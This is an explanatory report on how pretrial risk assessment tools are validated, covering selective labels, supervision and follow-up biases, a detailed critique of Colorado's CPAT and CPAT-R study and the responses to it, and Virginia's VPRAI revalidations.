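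*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, puts more trust in studies of missed court dates because missed dates depend less on policing. But they also depend on the court. In Bernalillo County, the share of defendants who missed court rose from 19.7 percent before the Covid pandemic to 33.5 percent after it. The researchers think the main cause was a 2022 state supreme court order that required extra status hearings, which gave people more dates to miss.

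### Only released people can fail

A person in jail has almost no opportunity to miss court or be arrested again. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases and found that only 0.01 percent of people denied bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died. Researchers therefore usually leave detained people out. The Bernalillo study dropped 9,901 closed cases because the defendant had spent no time in the community. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers have called this the selective-labels problem since a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues.

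The effect on the AUC depends on how judges choose whom to detain. A hypothetical court has 1,000 defendants, with 500 in the Low category, 300 in Medium and 200 in High. If the court released everyone, 10 percent of the Low defendants, 20 percent of the Medium and 40 percent of the High would fail. But its judges detain half of the Medium defendants and four-fifths of the High ones. The table gives the number of failures among the people released in each category.

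| How judges decide | Low | Medium | High | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release everyone | 50 of 500 | 60 of 300 | 80 of 200 | 0.685 |
| Follow the category alone | 50 of 500 | 30 of 150 | 16 of 40 | 0.629 |
| Also pick out the safest High defendants to release | 50 of 500 | 30 of 150 | 4 of 40 | 0.568 |
| Follow the category, but also detain 40 risky Low defendants | 20 of 460 | 30 of 150 | 16 of 40 | 0.741 |

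In the second row, the failure rate in each category is still correct, but the AUC falls because so few High defendants remain, and people who are mostly alike are harder to rank. Statisticians call this range restriction. In the third row, judges have information that the tool doesn't use, such as which High defendants have a relative to stay with. They release those people, and the tool's high scores look like mistakes.

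The AUC rises in the last row because judges' detention decisions removed some of the tool's mistakes from the sample. The judges detained 40 people with low scores, perhaps because of a threat or a plan to leave the country, and 30 of them would have failed. A validation on the people released would therefore overstate how well the tool ranks defendants. The tool and the 1,000 defendants are the same in every row, but a researcher who sees only the released people would get an AUC of 0.629, 0.568 or 0.741 and could not tell whether it was too high or too low.

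Leaving detained people in the sample and recording them as successes would be worse. If judges followed the category alone, doing so would reduce the AUC to 0.48, which is below chance.

How much this problem matters depends on how the court uses the tool. If judges use scores to decide whom to detain, the right group to test on is everyone who comes before them. If they use scores only to set conditions for people they have already decided to release, as APPR recommends for the PSA, the right group is the people released.

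### Estimating what detained people would have done

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to released people who resemble detained ones. If judges follow the category alone, counting each released High defendant five times and each released Medium defendant twice restores the correct AUC of 0.685. This works only if the data include everything that affected both the judge's decision and the outcome. The same method moves the estimate further from the truth in the third row of the table, from 0.568 to 0.540, and in the fourth, from 0.741 to 0.762. The method also requires everyone to have had some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

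Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways to handle detained people's missing outcomes when building a model to predict missed court dates. The methods were to assume that all detained people would have appeared, assume that none would have, leave them out, reweight the released people, or copy the outcomes of similar people who were released. They tried each method with three kinds of model. On released people, all 15 combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 is chance, but the predicted risks differed considerably between methods. Testing on released people therefore gave almost no guidance on which assumption was right.

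A more cautious approach is to calculate a range for the AUC. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does this for a credit score, where lenders never see whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Among applicants with above-median incomes, the AUC is 0.603 if rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as similar accepted ones. If they might have defaulted up to 1.25 times as often, the AUC could be between 0.567 and 0.653. The researcher has to choose the 1.25 limit, which the data cannot confirm.

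Differences between judges can narrow the range. Suppose a court assigns cases at random and its most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 High defendants, 30 of whom fail. If that judge had released the other ten, between 30 and 40 of the 100 would have failed. Because assignment is random, the same range applies to the High defendants of every judge in the court. Repeating this for each risk category gives a range for the AUC.

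*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) develops a general version of this reasoning and applies it to New York City bail judges. Earlier studies often assumed that judges agree on who is riskier and differ only in how much risk they accept, so that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict one would. Statistical tests frequently reject this assumption. The paper shows that the assumption adds nothing when estimating what would happen if judges released everyone, because detained people cannot commit pretrial misconduct and their outcomes are therefore already known. The method still requires that cases be randomly assigned to judges and that judges affect outcomes only through the decision to release. A lenient judge who also orders less supervision would violate the second condition.

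Randomised trials are of limited help. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial in four Utah counties that randomised whether a judge saw the PSA. The trial can show how seeing the score changes judges' decisions, but it did not randomise release, so nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. To estimate that, Imai and colleagues assume that they have every fact the judges used. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most places, because judges there made the first decision from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files. At an ordinary hearing, a judge also hears from lawyers and sees the defendant.

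### Supervision that prevents the failure

Release conditions also vary. Virginia's Praxis recommends closer supervision for people with higher scores, and if the supervision works, it prevents some of the failures that the tool predicted. Suppose the imaginary county gives its 200 High defendants reminders and help with transport, and their failures fall from 74 to 37. The county is better off, but the tool's AUC falls from 0.653 to 0.571. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the same effect in medicine and warns that a new model fitted to the later data would also reflect the old model's effect on outcomes.

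Supervision can raise the AUC too. If the county counts revocations as failures, and strict conditions lead to 20 more among High defendants, the AUC rises to 0.689. The tool would look better because the county's conditions had harmed the people scored as risky. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well after doctors start using it. A change in AUC after a court adopts a tool is therefore poor evidence of whether the tool is helping.

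Comparing people under the same conditions removes part of the problem, but officers and judges choose those conditions partly based on risks they can see. Data from before the court adopted the tool exclude its influence but still reflect earlier supervision. Imai and colleagues argue that even without these problems, a risk score is incomplete because it does not distinguish people whom an intervention would help from those who would fail anyway or do worse because of it.

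### How long to follow people

A defendant released for six months has more opportunities to fail than one whose case closes in a week. In Bernalillo County, the median time in the community was about 50 days, and 3 percent of defendants had less than a week. Some had no further court date to miss, but the study still counted them as successes.

Unequal follow-up can push a tool's AUC above 0.5 even when every defendant has the same monthly risk. Suppose each defendant has a 5 percent chance of a first failure in each month of release. Half have high scores and serious charges, and their cases last six months. The other half have low scores, and their cases last two months. About 26 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second will fail, which gives an AUC of 0.64.

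Following everyone for the same period avoids this, but many cases end before the period does. The Utah trial counted arrests over two years, which for some defendants would include time after the case had closed, when the pretrial decision no longer applied. Leaving out unfinished cases creates a different bias, because they tend to be the longer ones. The Bernalillo study left out 3,327 cases that were still pending when its study period ended. Researchers can instead use methods that compare people only while both are still at risk, but the result is not the ordinary AUC and has to be labelled accordingly.

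### Officers' scores and rebuilt scores

A researcher can use the scores that officers recorded at the time or rebuild scores from old records. Officers' scores reflect their errors, their judgement calls and any facts they could not find, so the AUC measures the tool as the court used it. Rebuilt scores test the formula itself, if the records contain all the items. Zilka and colleagues could not produce a reliable PSA score for missing court from their Texas data, and their rebuilt VPRAI scores ranged from 0 to only 5, well below that tool's maximum.

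Sometimes officers' scores cover too few people to be useful alone. Bernalillo County has a separate three-question tool for certain misdemeanours, with scores from 0 to 5. Staff policy excluded people with extensive criminal histories from assessment, so nearly all the recorded scores were low. For *The Judicial Designee Assessment and Misdemeanor Pretrial Release*, Ferguson, Goldberg and Guerin (2023) therefore had staff score additional past cases from records, which widened the range. But many of the higher scores then came from the added cases and most of the lower ones from the original assessments, so a difference in how staff scored the two groups could look like a difference in risk.

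Rebuilding scores also requires care with dates. A court database may now list a conviction that was still a pending charge on the day of the arrest, or a missed court date from the case under study. Including either gives the tool information that no officer had at the time, and including the missed court date also puts part of the outcome into the score.

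## Colorado's validation study from start to finish

Colorado's study of the CPAT involved nearly all of these choices. Between January 2018 and June 2020, Terranova and Ward, both criminologists at the University of Northern Colorado, retested the tool, designed a replacement called the CPAT-R and tried it in seven counties. The state and the university paid for the work. Their report has enough detail to check many of its figures against each other, and some can't be right.

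### Retesting the 2012 tool

The Pretrial Justice Institute, the JFA Institute and ten Colorado counties created the CPAT, according to Stanford Law School (2019). They sampled 2,000 people booked into county jails but used 1,315 of them to build the model.

The tool's 12 items add up to a maximum of 82 points. Age at first arrest can add 15 points, a pending case 13, a past prison sentence 10, not contributing to rent or mortgage payments 9, and not having a phone 5. Past missed court dates add no points, although predicting missed court dates is half of the tool's purpose.

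For the retest, Terranova and Ward collected 4,600 CPAT interviews from 2015 and 2016. They could match only 3,386 to court records and only 3,124 to the arrest records they also needed, so they lost between a quarter and a third of the interviews before the analysis. Of the people who remained, 43 percent had a new arrest or missed a court date. The AUC for that combined outcome was 0.58, which is "fair" on the study's scale.

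Terranova and Ward concluded that the CPAT "validates for all pretrial outcomes". They tested ten outcomes, and for four of them the AUC's confidence interval included 0.5. These were violent arrests (0.45 to 0.63), arrests for domestic violence or breaking a protective order (0.45 to 0.57), missed court dates that drew no response from the court, and missed court dates that drew only a mild one. In their table, they marked only the other six as likely to be beyond chance. Their conclusion depends on counting any AUC above 0.50 as valid, a standard that a tool with no ranking ability would meet about half the time.

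The AUC was 0.58 for the combined outcome but 0.54 for new arrests alone and for missed court dates alone. Part of the reason is that the test for new arrests counts 451 people who missed court but had no new arrest as successes, and the tool tends to give such people higher scores. If everyone who failed in any way had similar scores, an AUC of 0.58 for the combined outcome would correspond to about 0.56 for new arrests. The figure for missed court dates is also uncertain because one table in the study gives it as 0.54 and another as 0.59, without explanation.

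The weights had very little effect on the tool's AUC. When the researchers re-estimated the weights on the newer data, a pending case fell from 13 points to 2 and a past prison sentence from 10 to 1. The reweighted tool had the same AUC as the original (0.59 in this comparison), and so did a version that gave every item one point.

Terranova and Ward also surveyed 382 pretrial officers, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and held 14 focus groups. Members of all four professions objected that the score ignored past missed court dates. Many defence lawyers thought the phone and housing items penalised poverty. Several items rely on the defendant's own answers, and one judge worried that a defendant "need only fib a little" to change the score.

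### Building and piloting the CPAT-R

To choose items for the new tool, the researchers went back to the 2015–16 records and considered criminal history, missed court dates, the current charge, employment and housing. They used LASSO, a form of regression that drops items adding little to the prediction, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They ranked the remaining items by how much they contributed to the prediction and assigned each between one and three points. The tool had 11 items and a maximum score of 22 points. A shorter version used only six items, all from official records, so it needed no interview.

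On the 2015–16 data, the new tool's AUC was 0.72 for both the combined outcome and new arrests. In the pilot, it fell to 0.65 for the combined outcome and 0.59 for new arrests. The study says the first test used a randomly selected part of the old data, but a note under the results gives the sample as 3,124, which is everyone with arrest records. If the note is correct, the researchers tested the tool on the same people whose data they had used to build it, so some drop in the pilot was to be expected. They also changed the definition of a new arrest between the two tests, from an entry in criminal history records to a charge filed in court.

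The pilot ran from November 2018 to February 2019, and the researchers allowed about a year for cases to close. Officers used a random list to determine whether to complete only the CPAT or both tools. Of 5,263 people interviewed, 3,757 were free at some point before their cases ended. The comparison of tools covers 1,486 people with scores on all of them.

The table shows those results alongside results from the retest and a later test of the final tool. An asterisk means the 95 percent interval includes 0.5.

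| Outcome | CPAT, 2015–16 | CPAT, pilot | CPAT-R, pilot | Final CPAT-R, test sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest or FTA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| New arrest | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Serious new arrest | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.57* |
| Violent new arrest | 0.54* | 0.57* | 0.57* | 0.54* |
| FTA | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| FTA followed by a formal sanction | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
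| People | 3,386 (3,124 for arrests) | 1,486 | 1,486 | 500 |

In the pilot, the CPAT-R's advantage was mainly in predicting missed court dates, where its AUC was 0.06 higher than the CPAT's. The difference was 0.02 for new arrests and zero for violent arrests. This fits the tools' design, since the CPAT-R has two items about past missed court dates and the CPAT has none.

Even that advantage may be overstated. During the pilot, officers based their recommendations on the CPAT score, and all seven counties set supervision using a grid that included the CPAT category. If courts detained or closely supervised people with high CPAT scores, the old tool's AUC would fall more than the new tool's, for the reasons given earlier. The study does not estimate the size of this effect.

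The researchers tested a four-item version of the tool, and it ranked people almost as well as the full 11-item version. The four items were an arrest in the last year, any past missed court date, a missed court date in the last year, and a past violent arrest. The AUC for the combined outcome was 0.6660 with four items and 0.6661 with all 11. The researchers described the longer tool as slightly better and kept it, although the intervals around both figures ran from about 0.63 to 0.69.

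The pilot also included plots of predicted against observed failure to check calibration. For all three tools, predictions matched observed failure fairly well at low scores but diverged from it at high scores, which are the most likely to lead to detention.

### Errors by race and housing

The researchers next compared the CPAT-R's AUC by race and ethnicity in a sample of 1,266 people from the pilot. It was 0.70 for white defendants, 0.60 for Black defendants and 0.64 for Hispanic defendants. The differences among the three groups were not statistically significant, but the sample included only 186 Black defendants, and the interval for their AUC ran from 0.52 to 0.69.

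With a cut-off of 12 points, the false positive rate was 24 percent for white defendants, 37 percent for Black defendants and 29 percent for Hispanic defendants. White and Black defendants failed (had a new arrest or missed court) at nearly the same rate, 31 and 30 percent, so a difference in base rates does not explain the gap between them. Among defendants who scored 12 or more, 48 percent of white defendants failed, compared with 34 percent of Black defendants.

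The same table contains a copying error. It gives the share of wrong predictions as 41 percent for white, 50 percent for Black and 43 percent for Hispanic defendants, but the other figures in the row imply about 33, 42 and 36 percent. The printed figures are the same as those for the employment item in an appendix. Law Week Colorado's *What Will be the Future of Pretrial Assessment?* repeated the incorrect figures.

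Terranova and Ward then looked for items to remove. The item for a past violent arrest had the largest racial gap, and they reported that dropping it brought the false positive rates to 33 percent for white defendants and 29 percent for both Black and Hispanic defendants. These rates, which would have solved the problem, are impossible because the item was worth one point and the researchers lowered the cut-off from 12 to 9 at the same time. Anyone who had scored at least 12 would still score at least 11, so no group's false positive rate could have fallen from 37 to 29 percent.

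The next row of the table shows that the true false positive rates must have been at least 41 percent for Black defendants and 40 percent for Hispanic defendants. Those are the rates the researchers found when they kept the cut-off at 9 but took a point off the item for past missed court dates. That change can only lower scores, so it could not have raised the false positive rates. The results by sex also suggest that the printed rates by race are too low. The results by sex imply an overall false positive rate of about 36 percent, but the printed rates by race would average only 31 percent.

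This error affected the tool's design. The researchers also tried removing the item for past missed court dates, which brought the rates to 17 percent for white, 21 percent for Black and 22 percent for Hispanic defendants. They rejected that version because it missed more of the people who failed, and because removing only the violent-arrest item seemed to balance the groups just as well. With correct figures, they would have had to choose between a smaller racial gap and fewer missed failures.

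The gaps were larger by housing status than by race. One item added a point for anyone who had lived at the same address for less than a year or had no home. On its own, this item flagged 97 percent of the homeless defendants who had no failure and 22 percent of the housed ones. With the violent-arrest item removed, the tool had a false positive rate of 60 percent for homeless defendants and 31 percent for housed ones. Removing the housing item as well and using a new cut-off of 11 lowered these rates to 46 and 26 percent.

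### The final tool and its test

The final CPAT-R leaves out both items. It also counts only current problems with alcohol or drugs, so 430 people who had reported only a past problem would lose a point. The nine remaining items are these:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more past arrests | 3 |
| An arrest in the last year | 3 |
| Any past FTA | 3 |
| An FTA in the last year | 3 |
| Not working, studying, retired, disabled or caring for children at home | 2 |
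| An active warrant | 2 |
| A pending charge | 1 for a misdemeanour, 2 for a felony |
| A current alcohol or drug problem, by the defendant's own account | 1 |
| First arrest at 20 or younger | 1 |
| Highest possible total | 20 |

One missed court date can count twice, so a person who missed court eight months ago gets 6 points from that event alone. Being out of work would bring the total to 8, the start of Category 2.

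Terranova and Ward tested this version on 500 people. The AUC was 0.66 for the combined outcome, 0.57 for new arrests (interval 0.51 to 0.64) and 0.69 for missed court dates. For violent arrests it was 0.54, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.76, which is compatible with anything from a badly inverted ranking to a very good one. Violent arrests were so rare that the sample could hold only a handful. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of roughly that width for six violent arrests. Terranova and Ward advised courts to use the score only for the three main outcomes and to find other tools for specific kinds of offence.

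The false positive rates changed a good deal from one test to the next.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Homeless | Housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPAT, full pilot sample | 53% | 64% | 52% | 79% | 51% |
| CPAT-R as piloted | 24% | 37% | 29% | not given | not given |
| CPAT-R without the two items | 26% | 34% | 31% | 46% | 26% |
| Final CPAT-R, test sample | 19% | 13% | 13% | 36% | 15% |

In the test sample, the racial gap reversed. Terranova and Ward took the results as evidence of minimal bias, but only 82 of the 500 people were Black, and about 53 of those had no failure. The 13 percent rate for Black defendants represents about seven of those 53 people. Allowing for chance, the true rate for Black defendants could be from 17 percentage points below the white rate to 5 points above it. The cut-off may also have changed. The previous comparison used 11 points, and Category 3 of the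 final tool starts at 12, but the study doesn't give the cut-off for this test. The AUC was still lower for Black defendants (0.62) than for white defendants (0.71), although that difference alone doesn't show whether the tool treats them fairly.

The 21-point housing gap is harder to attribute to chance because its interval runs from roughly 6 to 36 points. The study reports that this difference was larger than the others. It also reports an AUC of 0.69 for homeless defendants and 0.62 for housed ones, but the labels are probably swapped. The 0.69 has the narrower interval, which should belong to the 412 housed people rather than the 88 homeless ones.

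### What the four categories add

The CPAT-R assigns each person a category from 1 to 4, which the court receives. The study gives the share of people in each category who had no new arrest and the share who never missed court. The last column of this table comes from Terranova's *Construction and Implementation of the CPAT-R* (2024), a presentation to Adams County officials that uses the same data.

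| Category | Points | No new arrest | No FTA | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7 | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| 2 | 8–11 | 82% | 71% | 59% |
| 3 | 12–14 | 78% | 67% | 55% |
| 4 | 15–20 | 74% | 66% | 54% |

In Category 4, the highest risk category, 26 percent of people had a new arrest, compared with about 20 percent of everyone released in the pilot. More than half of the people in Category 4 had neither a new arrest nor a missed court date.

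The tool separates Category 1 from the rest but hardly distinguishes between the other three. The chance of some failure rises from 11 percent in Category 1 to 41 percent in Category 2, then only to 45 percent in Category 3 and 46 percent in Category 4. If Categories 2, 3 and 4 were equally large, the AUC among the people in them would be 0.52. So although the AUC for the whole tool is 0.66, a judge learns very little from whether a defendant is in Category 2 or Category 4.

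Some of the figures for Category 1 are also in doubt. The study reports a 97 percent rate of no new arrest alongside odds of success of 8.48. Those odds mean that 8.48 people succeed for each one who fails, a success rate of 89 percent. A 97 percent rate would mean odds of about 32. Terranova's later table repeats this mismatch and adds another. It lists a combined success rate of 89 percent with odds of 4.60, which correspond to 82 percent.

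Arithmetic alone can't show which Category 1 figures are correct, because the three printed percentages are consistent with each other and so are the three that the odds imply. The share of people in this lowest category who were arrested again is therefore either 3 percent or 11 percent. Category 2's rate of 18 percent is six times the first figure but less than twice the second.

### The ACLU's objections

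The ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, objected to both tools in a letter of 29 October 2020. Flynn (2021) attached the letter to a Mesa County ruling, *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)*. Rebecca Wallace and Aaron Horowitz wrote the letter and relied almost entirely on Terranova and Ward's own tables. Some of their objections are stronger than others.

They argued first that the CPAT wrongly labels Black people as high risk more often than white people. The tables support this, showing a false positive rate of 64 percent for Black people and 53 percent for white people. That gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of several thousand, and the two groups failed at similar rates (33 and 35 percent).

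They were also right that the CPAT produces more false positives among homeless people, but they misread the figure. Nearly 79 percent of the homeless people who succeeded had been scored as high risk. The letter reported this as the share of homeless people in the highest category who succeeded, and compared it with 51 percent for housed people. The correct shares are 51 percent for homeless people and 62 percent for housed people, so a high score was more often followed by failure when the person was homeless.

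The claim that the CPAT-R may be even more discriminatory rests on weaker evidence. Wallace and Horowitz noted that the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.2 times the white rate under the CPAT and 1.5 times under the CPAT-R. But both rates were much lower under the CPAT-R, and the gap between them was nearly the same (11 and 13 points). Their figures also come from the pilot version. The ratio was about 1.3 for the version without the two items and below 1 in the final test.

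Wallace and Horowitz distrusted that final test, with some reason. They pointed out that about two-thirds of the people who missed court in 2015–16 received a formal sanction such as a warrant, compared with only about a third in the pilot. Terranova and Ward used court records both times and did not explain the change.

The letter also argued that neither tool predicts violence or flight, the two risks it says should matter most in a pretrial decision. Every test supports the objection about violence, but the evidence on flight is more mixed. The final CPAT-R had its best result, an AUC of 0.73, for missed court dates that led to a formal sanction. A warrant doesn't prove that someone fled, but it is closer to flight than an ordinary missed date. Wallace and Horowitz acknowledged that this was the only specific outcome on which the new tool clearly beat the old one, and criticised the researchers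 for not making it the main outcome.

Their most effective objection was to ask what use Category 4 is as a high-risk category if 74 percent of the people in it have no new arrest and 66 percent attend every hearing. The answer depends partly on what a court takes the category to mean, but the small difference between Categories 2 and 4 makes the objection stronger than it was in the letter.

They went too far in arguing that the CPAT-R is worse than the CPAT at identifying high-risk people. For the old tool, they used the 2012 results, in which only 58 percent of people in Category 4 stayed out of trouble and 51 percent attended court. Those results come from the people whose records were used to build the CPAT, in different years and partly different counties from the 2020 study. The 2020 study gives no outcomes by category for the old tool on newer data, so its tables don't allow that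 comparison. It also doesn't report how many people fall into each CPAT-R category, so nobody can test the letter's prediction that the CPAT-R would put more people in jail.

The American Bail Coalition, whose industry earns money from cash bail, attacked the study on different grounds. Its director, Jeff Clayton, told Law Week Colorado that the pilot's racial gap meant 13 in every 100 Black people would be rated too high. The 13-point gap applies only to people who had no failure, so the figure is about 9 in every 100 Black defendants released.

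### How the researchers and counties replied

In Boulder Weekly's *Analyzing the risk*, Terranova answered that it was "a bit of a stretch" to call a tool biased based on the false positive rate alone. She said the rate is a descriptive statistic with no threshold for bias. No agreed threshold exists, but a researcher can still test whether a gap is likely to be due to chance. For the pilot's 13-point gap, the interval is roughly 4 to 22 points.

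Ward said they had not found that being Black led to a higher score, but in the pilot, Black defendants averaged 10.3 points and white defendants 9.0. He may have been referring to a separate test, which found no sign that the link between score and failure depended on race.

Monica Rotner, who manages Boulder County's pretrial programme, conceded that assessment tools maintain society's biases. She said her staff interview defendants, can override the score and never base a recommendation on the CPAT alone. The county's district attorney, Michael Dougherty, preferred an imperfect tool to decisions that vary from judge to judge. The study did not measure whether overrides reduce or increase errors, or whether judges agree more often when they have a score.

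The university's publicity was worded more confidently than the study. Ward calls the CPAT-R "balanced" with respect to race, ethnicity and gender in *Researchers Improve Bail Risk Assessment Tool in Colorado* (Corder, 2020). NAPSA (2024), an association of pretrial agencies, reviewed the Colorado study among others and found no bias or disparities in most of them. The review's summary table has columns for gender and race but not for housing, where the Colorado tool had its largest gap.

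### Mesa County's order and present practice

On 1 March 2021, Brian Flynn, chief judge of the district that covers Mesa County, withdrew the county's bond guidelines. Mesa had taken part in the pilot. The guidelines used the CPAT to help form recommendations to judges and allowed some people to leave jail before seeing a judge. Flynn quoted three claims from the ACLU's letter and found it appropriate to withdraw the guidelines "given the assertions" in it.

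He did not rule on whether the three claims were correct. The tables support two of them, about the CPAT's errors and about Black and white people failing at equal rates. The third, that the CPAT-R may be more discriminatory, relies on the pilot version. The order didn't ban the tool. Pretrial staff could still send reports and recommendations to the court, and judges could still consider any information they thought appropriate.

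Sources disagree on whether Colorado law requires pretrial risk tools. Boulder Weekly describes a 2013 law that encouraged the tools without requiring them, while Kern's *Collaboration to Improve Pretrial Risk Assessment Earns National Recognition* (2024), a university article, states that the law requires judges to use one. Both could be true if counties can choose whether to have a tool, but judges must use one where it exists. The Colorado Commission on Criminal and Juvenile Justice's *Implement Pretrial Risk Assessment Processes and Training* (2018) recommended the CPAT to all counties but left them free to choose something else. The Colorado General Assembly's bill *SB20-161* (2020) proposed requiring every county to have a pretrial programme with a state-approved tool.

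In October 2017, 25 of Colorado's 64 counties used the CPAT. By July 2024, most counties had adopted the CPAT-R, according to Kern, who doesn't list them. She also reports that more people have received low-risk scores since the change, but gives no figures. She writes that the tool validated higher than any other in the country, but Terranova and Ward's own report gives an AUC of 0.65 for the PSA and an Ohio tool, the same as for the CPAT-R in its pilot.

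Ward told Kern that researchers should re-examine risk tools every five to ten years. The results that Terranova presented to Adams County in 2024 came from people arrested in the winter of 2018–19, before the Covid pandemic changed how Colorado's courts and jails worked. Dougherty said that pandemic policies in Boulder County dramatically increased releases without money bond for people with high CPAT scores. A new validation there would include many people whom the court might previously have detained, so its AUC would not be directly comparable with the pilot's.

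## Revalidating over time and in new places: Virginia and the federal courts

A finished risk tool keeps the same items and weights, but the people it scores and the records it relies on change. For about 20 years, researchers in New York City kept finding that having a home telephone helped predict a defendant's risk. In *The Re-validation of the Federal Pretrial Services Risk Assessment (PTRA)*, a 2012 article from the federal courts' administrative office, Cadigan, Johnson and Lowenkamp use the telephone as an example of an item likely to stop predicting risk, because people were giving up landlines. Crime, policing, drug use, bail laws and the way clerks record missed court dates also change.

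Some of these changes make a tool's items worse at distinguishing people who fail from people who don't, which lowers the AUC. Others make failure more or less common at every score, which can leave the AUC unchanged while making the failure rate given for each risk category wrong. Researchers revalidating a tool have to check for both problems and allow for the usual drop in AUC when a tool is tested on new people. Virginia and the federal courts have both retested their tools several times.

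### Virginia's 2003 instrument

The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services built the first VPRAI from interviews and records of 1,971 people who were arrested in seven localities between July 1998 and June 1999 and later released by the courts. In the department's 2003 report, *Assessing Risk Among Pretrial Defendants in Virginia*, VanNostrand started with 50 possible predictors of a missed court date or new arrest. She tested most of them one at a time with a chi-square test, which checks whether failure rates differ between groups by more than chance would explain. For items such as age and income, she used the Mann–Whitney test, which is closely related to the AUC, but she did not apply it to the tool's total score.

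She then used logistic regression, which estimates each item's effect while holding the others constant, and kept nine items. She judged the resulting model mainly by the share of correct predictions, a pseudo R² and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The pseudo R² was 0.151, on a scale where 0 means the items add nothing. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test checks calibration by comparing predicted and actual failures among people with similar predicted risks, and it showed no significant mismatch.

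VanNostrand did not report an AUC, but her table of failure rates by score implies an AUC of about 0.71. Grouping the scores into the tool's five levels lowers it to 0.70. Both figures are probably too high because they come from the same 1,971 people whose data were used to set the tool's weights.

To turn the regression results into points, she set the smallest effect to 0.5, scaled the others in proportion and rounded. By that rule, two or more convictions for failing to appear come to 1.4, which rounds to 1, but the tool gave them 2 points, more than it gave any other item.

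VanNostrand's checks for bias also contain an error. The tables by race put 254 Black and 390 white defendants in Level 2, a total of 644, but only 461 people of any race were in that level. These tables therefore can't support her conclusion that the tool classified Black and white defendants consistently. The tables by sex and income add up correctly.

### The 2009 retest

By 2005 every pretrial agency in Virginia was using the tool. VanNostrand and Rose (2009), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment in Virginia*, drew a random sample of up to 500 cases from each of ten agencies. They excluded people detained throughout and cases with no known outcome, which left 2,778 defendants. The overall failure rate was almost the same as in the original sample, but failure rates differed much less between risk levels.

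| Risk level | Failure rate, 1998–99 arrests | Failure rate, 2005 arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 13.9% |
| Below average | 19% | 17.9% |
| Average | 27% | 27.4% |
| Above average | 40% | 33.2% |
| High | 53% | 37.0% |
| Everyone | 28% | 27.5% |

VanNostrand and Rose concluded that the tool "accurately classifies defendants according to their likelihood of pretrial failure" because the failure rate rose with each level. A rise of only one point per level would also have met that standard. Their validation does not report an AUC or the number of people in each level, but the rates in the table and the overall rate of 27.5 percent mean that the AUC could have been at most 0.64, and only if everyone had been in either the Low or the High level. With equal numbers in each level, it would be about 0.63. The fall from 0.70 is too large to be due to chance.

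Part of the decline must be the usual loss when a tool is applied to people it wasn't built on. The item for outstanding warrants is an example. In the 1998–99 data, a warrant in another locality doubled the odds of failure, a larger effect than any other item except repeated convictions for failing to appear. But only 5 percent of the sample had a warrant, so that estimate depended on about 100 people. In the 2005 data the item had no significant effect, and VanNostrand and Rose dropped it. They described the eight-item version as slightly better, although the difference in failure rates between the Low and High levels widened only from 23.1 to 23.2 percentage points.

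The courts' decisions may account for some of the rest. Courts detained 15 percent of the original sample until their cases ended, and 35 percent of the 2005 sample. If the additional people detained had high scores, the people released would have been more alike and harder to rank. Officers were also using the scores by 2005, and closer supervision of people in the High level could have prevented some of their failures.

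VanNostrand and Rose ran a second test on all 7,174 people released to pretrial supervision in 2005. Only 2.9 percent of them had a new arrest, compared with 21.5 percent in the ten-agency sample. The groups are different, but a gap of that size is more likely to come from how staff recorded outcomes than from supervision. For the larger group, the researchers used the reason staff gave for closing the case, so an arrest that did not end supervision might not have counted. For the ten-agency sample, staff looked up what happened in each case.

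Half of the failures in the larger group were technical violations, which are breaches of release conditions such as failing a drug test. These rose from 2.2 percent in the Low level to 18 percent in the High level, more steeply than missed court dates or arrests. If each level had the same number of people, the AUC for the wider outcome that includes technical violations would be about 0.66. The tool therefore looks better when failure includes these violations, which officers themselves detect and report.

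### The 2016 revision and current use

Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance produced a revised tool in 2016. They built it on 14,383 cases, seven times as many as the original used, according to Stanford Law School's *VPRAI Factsheet* (2019). The new version still had eight items, but the points changed considerably.

| Item | 2003 | 2009 | Current tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felony charge | 1 | 1 | 3, only for drugs, theft or fraud |
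| Charge already pending | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outstanding warrant elsewhere | 1 | – | – |
| Any adult conviction | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two or more failures to appear | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Less than a year at current address | 1 | 1 | – |
| Employment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| History of drug abuse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under active supervision | – | – | 2 |
| Highest possible total | 10 | 9 | 14 |

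Repeated failures to appear went from the heaviest item to one of the lightest. A violent felony charge now adds points only if the person also faces a drug, theft or fraud felony. This fits the earlier data from 1998–99, in which 24 percent of people charged with violence failed, compared with 40 percent of those charged with drug offences. After so many changes, the 2003 and 2009 results are not evidence about the tool officers use today.

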